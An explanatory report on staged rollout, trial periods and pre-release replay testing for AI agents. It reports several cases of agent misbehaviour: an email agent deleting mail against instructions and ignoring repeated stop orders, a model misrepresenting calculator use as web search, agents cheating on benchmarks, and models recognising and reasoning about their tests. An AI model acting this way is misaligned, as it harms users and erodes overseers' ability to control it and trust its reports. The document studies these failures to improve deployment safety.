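# Staged deployment and trial periods for AI agents

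## What an AI agent is and how one is put into use

Staged deployment means putting an AI agent into use gradually. A few people use it before many do, and it gets small tasks and narrow permissions before larger ones. A trial period is a limited time of closely supervised work, after which someone decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the agent. Software companies were releasing ordinary programs in stages years before AI agents existed, and much of the method carries over. But an agent on trial sends real messages and changes real records, so a trial that goes badly can cause harm.

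### A model with tools

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund policy, pays the money back and writes to the customer to confirm.

This agent is built around a model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its output depends on its weights (or parameters), the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. By itself the model can only write, so it can promise a refund but needs tools to pay one. A tool is ordinary software that the model operates by writing a request in a fixed format. The shop's engineers might supply separate tools to fetch an order, check a customer's identity and make a payment. They also write the instructions, a standing text that sets out the job and its rules, for instance that any refund above $100 must go to a manager.

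The model reads the customer's message and writes a request to a tool. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. This cycle repeats until the task is done or the software reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents in these terms, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires planning, adaptation over many uncertain steps, and action on the environment with little or no human oversight.

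Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of steps in advance. A refund workflow would always look up the order by its number. If the customer has lost the number, an agent could search by email address or ask for the delivery date. Because agents choose their own steps, they are useful for jobs that nobody can script, but nobody can list beforehand everything they might do. Anthropic warns that errors can compound as the steps accumulate, and recommends extensive testing in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm.

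An agent's behaviour over a long job also depends on its context window, the limited amount of text the model can work from at once. The window has to hold the instructions, the correspondence and the result of every tool the agent uses. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the window fills, though the decline is more gradual in some models than in others. Part of the reason is that the model relates every token (a word or fragment of a word) to every other, so *n* tokens give *n*² pairs, and a correspondence ten times as long has a hundred times as many. During a long dispute about a kettle, the model may therefore recall the shop's $100 rule less accurately. When the window is nearly full, the software can have the model summarise the exchange and continue from the summary, but the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

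The other part is memory, which consists of notes that the agent stores outside the window and that the software brings back when they are relevant. A note might record that a customer already had a refund last month. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while an agent works, so these notes are one way its behavior can change from one day to the next.

An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps it takes on one task. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. If an agent skips the identity check but happens to pay the right customer, the result is still correct. A trajectory can also end with "your refund is on its way" when no payment has gone out, so an examiner has to check the shop's accounts as well as what the agent wrote.

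### Same weights, new version

A version of an agent is one fixed combination of weights, instructions, tools and settings. Changing any of them makes a new version. If the shop raises the limit on its payment tool from $100 to $1,000, or adds a tool that cancels subscriptions, the weights stay the same. But the agent can now do damage that it could not do before, and no earlier test included that choice.

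Changing an agent's tools can alter its behaviour even if the model stays the same. When Anthropic's engineers built an agent for programming tasks, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths (addresses that count from the current folder) after the agent had moved to a different folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full addresses, and the model then used it flawlessly. This fixed the problem, but other tool changes may not be improvements. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* evaluates the model and its harness together, and recommends rerunning automated tests on every change to the agent and every model upgrade. Changes also carry risk in conventional software. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers, attributes most of the company's incidents to the release of new code or configuration.

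Memory makes the edges of a version blurry. The refund agent's notes grow with every customer, so in December it works from text that it did not have in June, although nobody has released anything. Huo and colleagues favour letting agents store lessons from past work, and they suggest updating the instructions, memory or tools to include those lessons. They also ask who audits the change when an agent alters its own behaviour, and they leave the question open. A shop that lets its agent write rules into its own instructions is in effect releasing new versions without anyone deciding to. (Retraining, which changes the weights themselves, raises the same difficulty in a sharper form.)

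### From training to general release

A developer usually starts by training the model, adjusting its weights first on a large body of text and then on narrower material that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Pre-deployment evaluation comes next, and includes any test of a version before it does real work.

Anthropic sketches a test for an agent that handles refunds. The agent has to deal with a frustrated customer, often played by a second model. To pass, it must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. Software checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, while another model grades whether the explanation was clear and the tone sympathetic. Anthropic calls one attempt at such a test a "trial", which is different from a trial period in live use. One attempt proves little, because the same agent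 may handle the same request differently the next time. Customers expect a refund agent to work every time, but one that succeeds three times out of four has only a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. For ordinary programs, engineers have a rough standard in the share of the code that their tests have run, but they can learn very little from that figure about an agent's possible trajectories. Practitioners rely instead on judgement, which differs from project to project. Huo and colleagues' checklist for organisations includes a full rehearsal in a staging environment, a copy as close as possible to the working system. It also requires procedures for human oversight and for returning to an earlier version, because even well-tested agents fail under conditions that nobody foresaw.

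Internal use follows the tests, and in this stage the company's own staff give the agent real tasks. This is live use, since the data and the consequences are real even if no outsider has access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after adding safeguards. The company concludes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use. This is OpenAI's account of its own product and also a defence of its release policy, but the failures it reports are unflattering to the company.

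The next stage is a limited release to some outside customers or for some kinds of task, followed by general release to everyone eligible. At this point, production monitoring, which means watching the live system, replaces testing. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring catches problems that artificial tests miss, but that those problems reach users before the developers know of them.

When a shop rents a model from a developer and adds its own tools, instructions and customer records, the resulting refund agent is a new version. It starts this path again from evaluation, even though the model itself has been through its developer's evaluations and perhaps months of general use.

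### Where staged introduction comes from

In a canary release, engineers send a new version of a program to a small group of users first. The name comes from miners, who once carried canaries underground because gas would overcome the birds first. *Canary Release* (2014), an article for programmers, describes how engineers install the new version where no user can reach it, direct a few users to it, add more as confidence grows, and send everyone back to the old version if something breaks. Some companies begin with their own employees, as Facebook did at the time.

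Google gives the example of a new version with a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. Releasing it to 5% of traffic instead of to everyone reduces the failures from 20% of all requests to 1% (0.20 × 0.05), and engineers can still see the fault clearly by comparing the small group with the users who kept the old version. The group must be large enough, and the comparison long enough, to include a representative sample of what users really do. Google does not rely on tests alone because the test environment is never quite the same as the real one and the tests probably miss some situations.

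This calculation makes two assumptions that fit agents poorly. The first is that failures are easy to detect. A failed web request usually returns an error code, but a message wrongly refusing a refund looks like any other polite reply. The second is that every failure costs about the same. A refund agent with a high refund limit can lose more in one bad decision than in a hundred small ones, so a small share of the traffic does not ensure a small loss.

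The best-known early case of staged release in AI is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but declined to release it, citing malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and phishing. It published a much smaller model instead. In May it released a 345-million-parameter version and gave selected partners the larger ones, calling the procedure "staged release". Each stage was meant to leave time to study the effects before the next.

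OpenAI released the full model in November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* lists what the company had learned by then. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the final increase in size added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

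OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each with a larger model whose weights anyone could download and keep, so it could delay later releases but could not withdraw earlier ones. An agent running on its owner's computers can remain the same version throughout its stages while its exposure grows, and the owner can switch it off.

OpenAI later adopted a policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from their use, and applying the lessons to the next ones. An early statement, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, stressed that society needs time to adjust. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* goes further and holds that deployment helps safety if progress is gradual. It attributes the caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that human-level AI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed policy research at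 the company, rejected this history. He maintained that OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing the model incrementally and sharing lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes the more useful criticism in Nolan's article. He observed that the method works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit that description. Experience with one version helps with the next only as far as the two are alike. OpenAI grants that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected that a gradual rollout may still expose the public to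 harmful behaviour before anyone has fixed it.

### Misuse and malfunction

A company may limit access to a system because it worries about what users will do with it or about what the system itself will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates these into risks from malicious use and risks from malfunctions, and counts both unreliability and loss of human control as malfunctions. OpenAI also lists "human misuse" and "misaligned AI" as separate kinds of failure. People easily confuse the two concerns in public debate because companies visibly respond to both in the same way, by releasing the system to a small group of users first.

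Misuse and faults in the agent itself call for different precautions. Vetting users makes sense if the worry is misuse, as with GPT-2, which could only produce text and needed a person to send the phishing email. Vetting doesn't stop a refund agent from paying the wrong customer, or from closing complaints unanswered because it was instructed to reduce the number of open tickets, since it will do these things for honest users too. A month of use by trustworthy employees may reveal such faults, but it will reveal almost nothing about fraud, because the employees are not trying to defraud anyone. Some cases involve both problems. A swindler who talks the agent into paying twice has bad intentions, but he has also found a fault, and repairing it protects the shop whether or not the next customer is honest.

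Trial periods for agents are mainly a response to doubt about how the agent itself will behave, and that doubt is the concern here. Longer testing before release can't fully settle it, because the shop's test customers are actors or other models, its test orders are invented and its test payments move no money. The agent deals with real customers, records and money only at the refund desk. This leaves the question of what to do when an agent can be fully tested only by doing the job.

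## Why some failures appear only in live use, and what replaying real work can show first

A live-only failure is a fault that tests before release did not reveal and that appears when the agent does real work. Some faults that users discover don't qualify, because an ordinary test would have caught them. For example, if a shop never tests whether its agent refers large refunds to a manager, and the agent pays out $150 on its first morning without doing so, the shop should write that test. Trials on real customers are costly, so only faults that careful testers would also miss can justify them.

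Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had both kinds of fault in the spring of 2026. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls. According to LeadDev, an outlet for software engineers, this measurably reduced the quality of the agent's code, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later. If the loss was measurable, a wider set of ordinary coding tests could probably have revealed it beforehand.

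The other fault was much harder to find. On March 26 Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the change cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2026). The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Few testers leave a session for an hour and then return to it. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) adds that two unrelated changes masked the symptoms. Anthropic reports that neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the users' complaints at first.

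With hindsight, anyone could write a test for idle sessions. Almost every live-only failure looks like something a test could have caught once somebody understands it, so the line between live-only failures and missed tests depends on what a competent tester could have thought of in advance. The causes of live-only failures are more stable than the individual faults.

### Work that outgrows the test

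Summer Yue, who directs Meta's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), published a much-discussed example in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to delete and waited for her approval. This worked for weeks. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

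The agent started deleting emails. A screenshot on Willison's blog (2026) shows Yue asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent ran commands to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of mail to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer running it. By then it had removed hundreds of emails.

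Yue said the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, the summarising of a nearly full context window, and that the summary lost her instruction. This is her own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also presents the story as something she reported.

Some details don't fit the compaction account well. When Yue confronted the agent, it said it remembered her rule and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. That answer is weak evidence of what the context window contained during the deletions, since a model can write a fitting apology from the complaint alone. Yue raised another possibility in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, where she recalls deleting every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files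 and wonders whether she missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going despite three new orders to stop.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment based on the incident. The agent had an inbox, tools to list, read and delete mail, and an instruction not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it and sent a scripted message such as "continue", which authorised no deletions. The agent then deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions.

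The rule survived in only 25 of the summaries. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can distort the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, "suggest deletions" had become "delete promotional and spam emails". The experiment can't show what happened on Yue's computer, but it makes her explanation plausible.

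A fault like this appears only above a threshold. The software compacts nothing while the inbox is small, so another month with the toy inbox would not have shown Yue the fault. Length also matters above the threshold. In one set of agent transcripts, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of planted rules when the text was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as the text grew.

Longer tests help only if they measure the right thing. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring) long enough to force compaction, often many times. Among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same when compaction came earlier and more often. But one benchmark, in which the agent rebuilds an existing program, set three rules against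 cheating, such as staying off the internet. On average, the first compaction summary left out about one of these rules, and the tenth left out about two.

The scores held up because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The cheating in their benchmark runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not cause it. Still, a test that scores only the finished product can run for hours without showing that the agent has lost a prohibition.

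### Rare faults, combinations and new requests

Tests miss other faults because those faults are rare. If a fault occurs in each task independently with probability *p*, the chance that *n* test tasks reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer once in 5,000 tasks. A test of 500 tasks then has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, while a shop with 2,000 requests a day will see it every two or three days on average. More tests of the same sort would eventually find this fault, but not one that is common in a situation the tests never create, such as the idle session in Claude Code.

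Parts that work well alone can also fail together. Anthropic says its word limit hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", and OpenAI suspected a similar interaction in its 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter its users. In Yue's account, too, each part does roughly what its designers wanted. The summariser preserves what the agent needs to finish the job, and the agent finishes the job described in its summary. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten components make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, before anyone varies the order or the settings.

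Users change what they ask, so even a test set that matched real work in June may not match it in December. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's chat models misbehaved from week to week. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed between that model and the next. The models' instructions also changed during those weeks, so users may not account for all of the variation. The release itself also causes some changes in use. If customers learn that the refund agent answers within seconds, they may start sending it warranty disputes they used to raise by phone, and no sample of earlier requests will contain those disputes.

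### Models that recognise a test

The remaining cause is specific to AI. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and then behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it may behave well because it expects examiners to judge it, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. OpenAI states that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

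Counting such mentions gives only a lower limit. The same paper examined six models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all six, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This shows that the models carry information about the difference, but not that they act on it.

Testers can reduce the problem if they know which cues reveal the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates cues in the task from cues in the environment. The researchers took real programming tasks that the institute's staff had given to Claude Code, summarised them, and ran them again inside the test software. If a model treats an ordinary task as a possible test only inside that software, the cue is in the environment, but if it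 treats an artificial task that way in any environment, the tester needs a more realistic task. Work that users have already requested is the most direct source of realistic tasks.

### Replaying past conversations

Replay means giving a new version records of past work and examining what it would have done. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, is a large example. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new forms of misbehaviour. Another model grades them for known forms, and the share of bad replies serves as the forecast for the release. After release, the team grades the new model's real replies in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

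The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the team removed identifying information first. The study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results therefore concern chat, in which ChatGPT may use tools such as web search but seldom carries out long tasks.

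For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 forms of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. It registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and revised them in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. It compared the forecasts with those from two simpler methods. The first used the previous model's rates as the forecast. The second estimated the new rates from past results on OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real messages that had provoked misbehaviour before.

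| Comparison | Deployment Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, all 27 comparable cases over three releases | 20 right | 16 right (challenging prompts) |
| Direction of change, the 13 cases that changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 right | 7 right (challenging prompts) |
| Closer estimate of the GPT-5.4 rate, 9 categories | 6 | 3 (challenging prompts) |
| Closer estimate of the GPT-5.4 rate, 20 categories | 11 | 9 (previous rate) |

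Deployment Simulation clearly beats the challenging prompts at predicting whether a fault will become more or less common, but its advantage over assuming no change is much less certain. Williams and colleagues had predicted that it would be more accurate on average across the 20 categories, and the data did not support this. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer estimate in 8 of 11 categories. Those cases matter most, but nobody can identify them before the release.

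The typical forecast was still fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 the forecast might be 15 or about 7. In the worst miss for GPT-5.4, the team forecast 1.7 cases of a fault called calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess.

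To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect replay would reproduce the real rates, so any gap must come from the replay setup. Most of the large errors came from the setup, and without them the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team has since corrected one suspected cause, a difference between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves users.

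### What the replay found, and what it could not find

Calculator hacking is also the method's main success. GPT-5.1 had a habit of doing arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to an earlier OpenAI post quoted by the forum user Jayjader. Nobody had thought to test for the habit. When Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from the older GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found it, even though it was absent from the recorded conversations. They ran the replay after GPT-5.1's release, so the result shows that the audit would have caught the habit beforehand, and they describe it as limited evidence from one relatively common fault.

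The sample size limits how rare a fault the audit can find. With about 700,000 conversations, the researchers put the threshold for an unknown fault at roughly 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. They assume the audit needs at least 10 examples to notice a fault, and one at that rate should turn up about 20 times and almost certainly at least 10. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate for a known fault at 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

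Replay did much better on evaluation awareness. The researchers showed conversations and test transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it which were evaluations. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how its overseers work.

| | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
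|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled an evaluation when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Most of the ordinary tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 labelled virtually all the coding and mathematics tests as evaluations when asked, but never mentioned an alignment test while doing them, so these figures do not mean that it was suspicious throughout every test. The close match between replay and real use is nonetheless good evidence that the replayed conversations contain few extra cues. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, makes a similar comparison and finds that its model mentions being tested about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in real use.

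### Replaying the work of agents

An agent is harder to replay than a chat model because its next step depends on the state of the files, websites and accounts it works with. Williams and colleagues write that rebuilding that state exactly may be impossible, but that connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

The researchers' solution is to have another model simulate the tools. They tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the tasks originally, and the researchers replayed them with GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 issued a command, the simulating model wrote a plausible result. It could consult the original trajectory, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code instead of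 simulating them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a third model one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% with all the aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, the rates of misbehaviour also roughly matched real use. That is encouraging, but it tests the simulator on an agent that tends to repeat its earlier choices. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts but, unlike for chat, does not compare them with later real use.

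*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes another method, LURE, which stays closer to recorded work. It replays a real agent trajectory and adds a test prompt at the end, so only the final request is artificial.

Outsiders can't run these tests on OpenAI's private records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with five OpenAI models. In related tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to give an outside auditor a rough idea of which faults are common.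 The public data also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

In the six categories of fault closest to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's job. An independent auditor of agents would need a public collection of long tasks that involve tools, and Sheahan and Carroll call on AI companies to help create one.

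### When the agent leaves the record

Shadow running is like replay, but uses current work. The agent receives real requests as they arrive, while a person or an older version does the job. The software keeps the agent's actions from taking effect, so its wrong decisions cannot harm customers.

Neither method can show how a customer would have responded if the new agent had acted differently from the old one. Suppose that in the recorded case the old refund agent asked for a photograph of the cracked kettle, and the customer sent one. The new agent would have asked for the order number instead, and the record contains no reply to that question. An examiner can stop there and judge only the question, pretend that the customer replied with a photograph, or have a model invent a reply. Shadow running has the same problem because the real customer is answering the old agent. If the shadow agent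 proposes a refund, nobody can observe whether paying it would have ended the complaint or led to a second claim.

The problem grows with the length of the task. If a new agent makes the same choice as the old one at 95% of steps, it has a 36% chance of being on the recorded path after 20 steps (0.95²⁰). Williams and colleagues note that coding tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, and that the original trajectory helps their simulator less when the new agent takes a substantially different path. In chat, they avoid most of this problem by judging a single reply. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but that may not hold for agents, whose mistakes can build up over a long task.

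Replay and shadow running can therefore show where a new version starts to behave differently from the old one, but they are much less able to show what would have happened next. How well they address each cause of live-only failure depends on this limit and on where their material comes from.

| Cause | Replay | Shadow running |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or longer work | Helps if the recorded jobs are long and the new agent goes through them from the start, including compaction | Helps, since the work has its real size, until withheld actions would have changed the later steps |
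| Rare faults | Helps down to a limit set by the number of records | Helps slowly, because cases arrive only as fast as real work |
| Parts that fail together | Helps for the parts in the replay, but simulated tools may hide a fault in the real ones | Helps for tools that read, less for tools that change things |
| New requests from users | Does not help with requests that came after the recording | Shows current requests, but not how users would respond to the new agent |
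| Evaluation awareness | Nearly removes the difference from real use in OpenAI's chat data | Should help, unless false confirmations from withheld tools give the test away |

Yue's arrangement was close to shadow running. The agent read real mail and was supposed to leave every deletion to her, but only a one-sentence instruction in its context window kept it from deleting emails itself. If the software had blocked deletions, the agent could still have lost that instruction and tried to delete the same emails, but Yue would have found the attempts in a log and her mail still in place.

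## Stages of access and the conditions for moving up

A stage is a level of exposure, defined by who uses the agent, how much work it gets and what it may do. A gate is the condition for moving to the next stage. The refund shop could begin with an agent that reads orders and drafts replies for two employees, and end with one that pays any customer up to $500 without supervision. The shop can get from the first stage to the last in many ways, because it can expand the agent's users, workload and permissions separately.

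| What the shop can widen | Narrow start | Wider stage | What may go wrong first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Employees | All customers | Requests that no employee would make, including fraud |
| Share of the work | 1% of requests | Every request | Rare faults become daily events |
| Tools | Looking up orders | Paying refunds, cancelling subscriptions | Wrong use of the new tool |
| Data | One order at a time | Full customer records | Leaks of private information |
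| Spending limit | $20 a refund | $500 a refund | Single expensive mistakes |
| Running time | One short exchange | A dispute over several days | Lost instructions as the context fills |
| Freedom to act | A manager approves every payment | A manager checks a sample afterwards | Errors that the manager used to catch |

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, separates an agent's authority (its permissions) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a research agent may work alone for hours with permission only to read, while a refund agent with a $5,000 limit may have to ask before every step. The Forum's template for authorising an agent has separate entries for reading, writing, outside messages, data exports, financial actions and changes of identity.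 It also suggests caps on spending and model use, since an agent that keeps repeating the same calls can run up a large bill without touching customer accounts.

### One change at a time

Making several changes at once makes it harder to find the cause of a problem. Suppose that on Monday a shop opens its refund agent to all customers, raises the agent's refund limit from $100 to $500 and stops requiring a manager to approve payments. By Friday the agent has paid a dozen claims that it should have refused. Customers may be making claims that employees never made, the agent may judge large claims badly, or it may be making the same mistakes as before, which the manager used to stop. Any one of these explanations or any combination of them could be right, so there are seven possibilities. The shop can look for clues in the individual cases, but it may have to reverse the changes one by one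 to find the cause.

If the shop had made the changes a week apart, it would have known to check the latest one first. That change still might not be the cause, since some faults need two changes together and others take more than a week to show. Seven changes at two weeks each would also take 14 weeks, and the model's developer may release an upgrade in the meantime, which adds another possible cause. A company with a lot of traffic can save time by giving random groups of requests different settings (a higher limit for one group, no approval for another, both for a third) and comparing the results. Detecting rare faults this way, though, takes more traffic than most companies have.

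The World Economic Forum recommends treating any expansion of scope, tools, autonomy or authority as a controlled change, which requires new evaluation evidence and an updated record. An investigator can at least use the record to see what changed and when.

### Four schemes and what they ask for

Several published schemes arrange these choices into ascending levels. *Safe Rollout*, from the software-hosting company GitHub, offers guidance for developers whose AI workflows change software projects. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four trust tiers for agents that help test and release software. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and its design uses services that AWS sells. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) sets out readiness levels for agents in large companies.

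| Scheme | Stages, from narrow to wide | Gate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Reports only; previews its changes; makes real changes to a safe test target; changes the live project | A judgement that the workflow deserves enough trust | Guidance without results |
| Baqar and colleagues | T0 recommends; T1 acts with approval; T2 acts within narrow limits; T3 acts freely, with a kill switch and continuous audit | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations; 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions; 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments | One case study as far as T2, with "anonymized/simulated" results |
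| AWS | T1 "probation", reads only; T2 writes, with approval for high-risk actions; T3 executes, with reviews of anomalies; T4 has full access, with audits afterwards | A score out of 100, held over 50 actions | A vendor's design without results |
| Sure | 0 stays in a sandbox; 1 finds and summarises information; 2 prepares actions for approval; 3 takes limited actions; 4 runs approved workflows | Controls that software enforces while the agent works | A proposal with illustrative cases |

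All four start with an agent that cannot change live systems, and all include a stage with some form of preview or approval before the agent may act independently. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes much the same progression without numerical gates, and states that its example is not an empirical evaluation. This agreement is weak evidence that the order is right. None of these works compares agents introduced in stages with similar agents introduced all at once, so the case for staged access rests mainly on reasoning and experience with ordinary software.

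The schemes differ more in their conditions for moving up. GitHub uses each of its middle steps to test something different. The preview shows what the workflow would do, so that reviewers can judge its decisions. In the next step, which GitHub calls shadow evaluation, the agent really acts, unlike in shadow running, but on a target that nobody depends on. This shows whether the changes themselves work, for instance whether two runs collide or the workflow creates the same item twice. GitHub also advises teams to save the workflow's prediction at the time of each decision, and to record whether a person or a program made each later correction. Otherwise an automatic edit could be mistaken for a person's judgment of the agent's work.

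Baqar and colleagues give the most specific thresholds, but how strict a threshold should be depends heavily on the job. An agent can leave T0 with four wrong recommendations out of 30, and T1 after its approvers have refused five of its 50 actions. Their example of a T2 action is withdrawing a new release that handles at most 20% of traffic. A needless withdrawal mostly wastes time, so an error rate of one in ten may be tolerable, but a shop would hardly accept that rate for payments. The paper does not derive its thresholds from the harm a mistake could do. Even 100 deployments without a failure are weak evidence against a rare fault.

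In their case study, the agents helped to release a web dashboard with about 5,000 simultaneous sessions, and spent two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2. They never reached T3, so the last gate remains untested. The reported results are also inconsistent. People overrode 12.6% of the agents' decisions according to the table but 14.3% according to the text, and the table lists one blocked policy violation where the text reports none. If either override rate also held during the weeks at T1, the agents missed the 90% agreement needed to leave that tier. The study illustrates how such tiers might operate, but it gives little reason to trust the particular numbers.

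AWS bases promotion on a weighted average of accuracy (25%), safety (20%), consistency (20%), compliance (20%) and efficiency (15%). An agent with zero for safety and perfect marks for everything else would score 80, which falls within the "trusted" tier of 71 to 90. AWS prevents this by setting a separate minimum for safety. If operators reject 30% of the agent's proposals, its safety mark cannot exceed 70. To enter a tier, the agent must stay at least five points above the tier's lower limit for the whole window, so it needs 46, 76 and 96 for the three promotions. Every new agent starts in probation, however well it did in tests.

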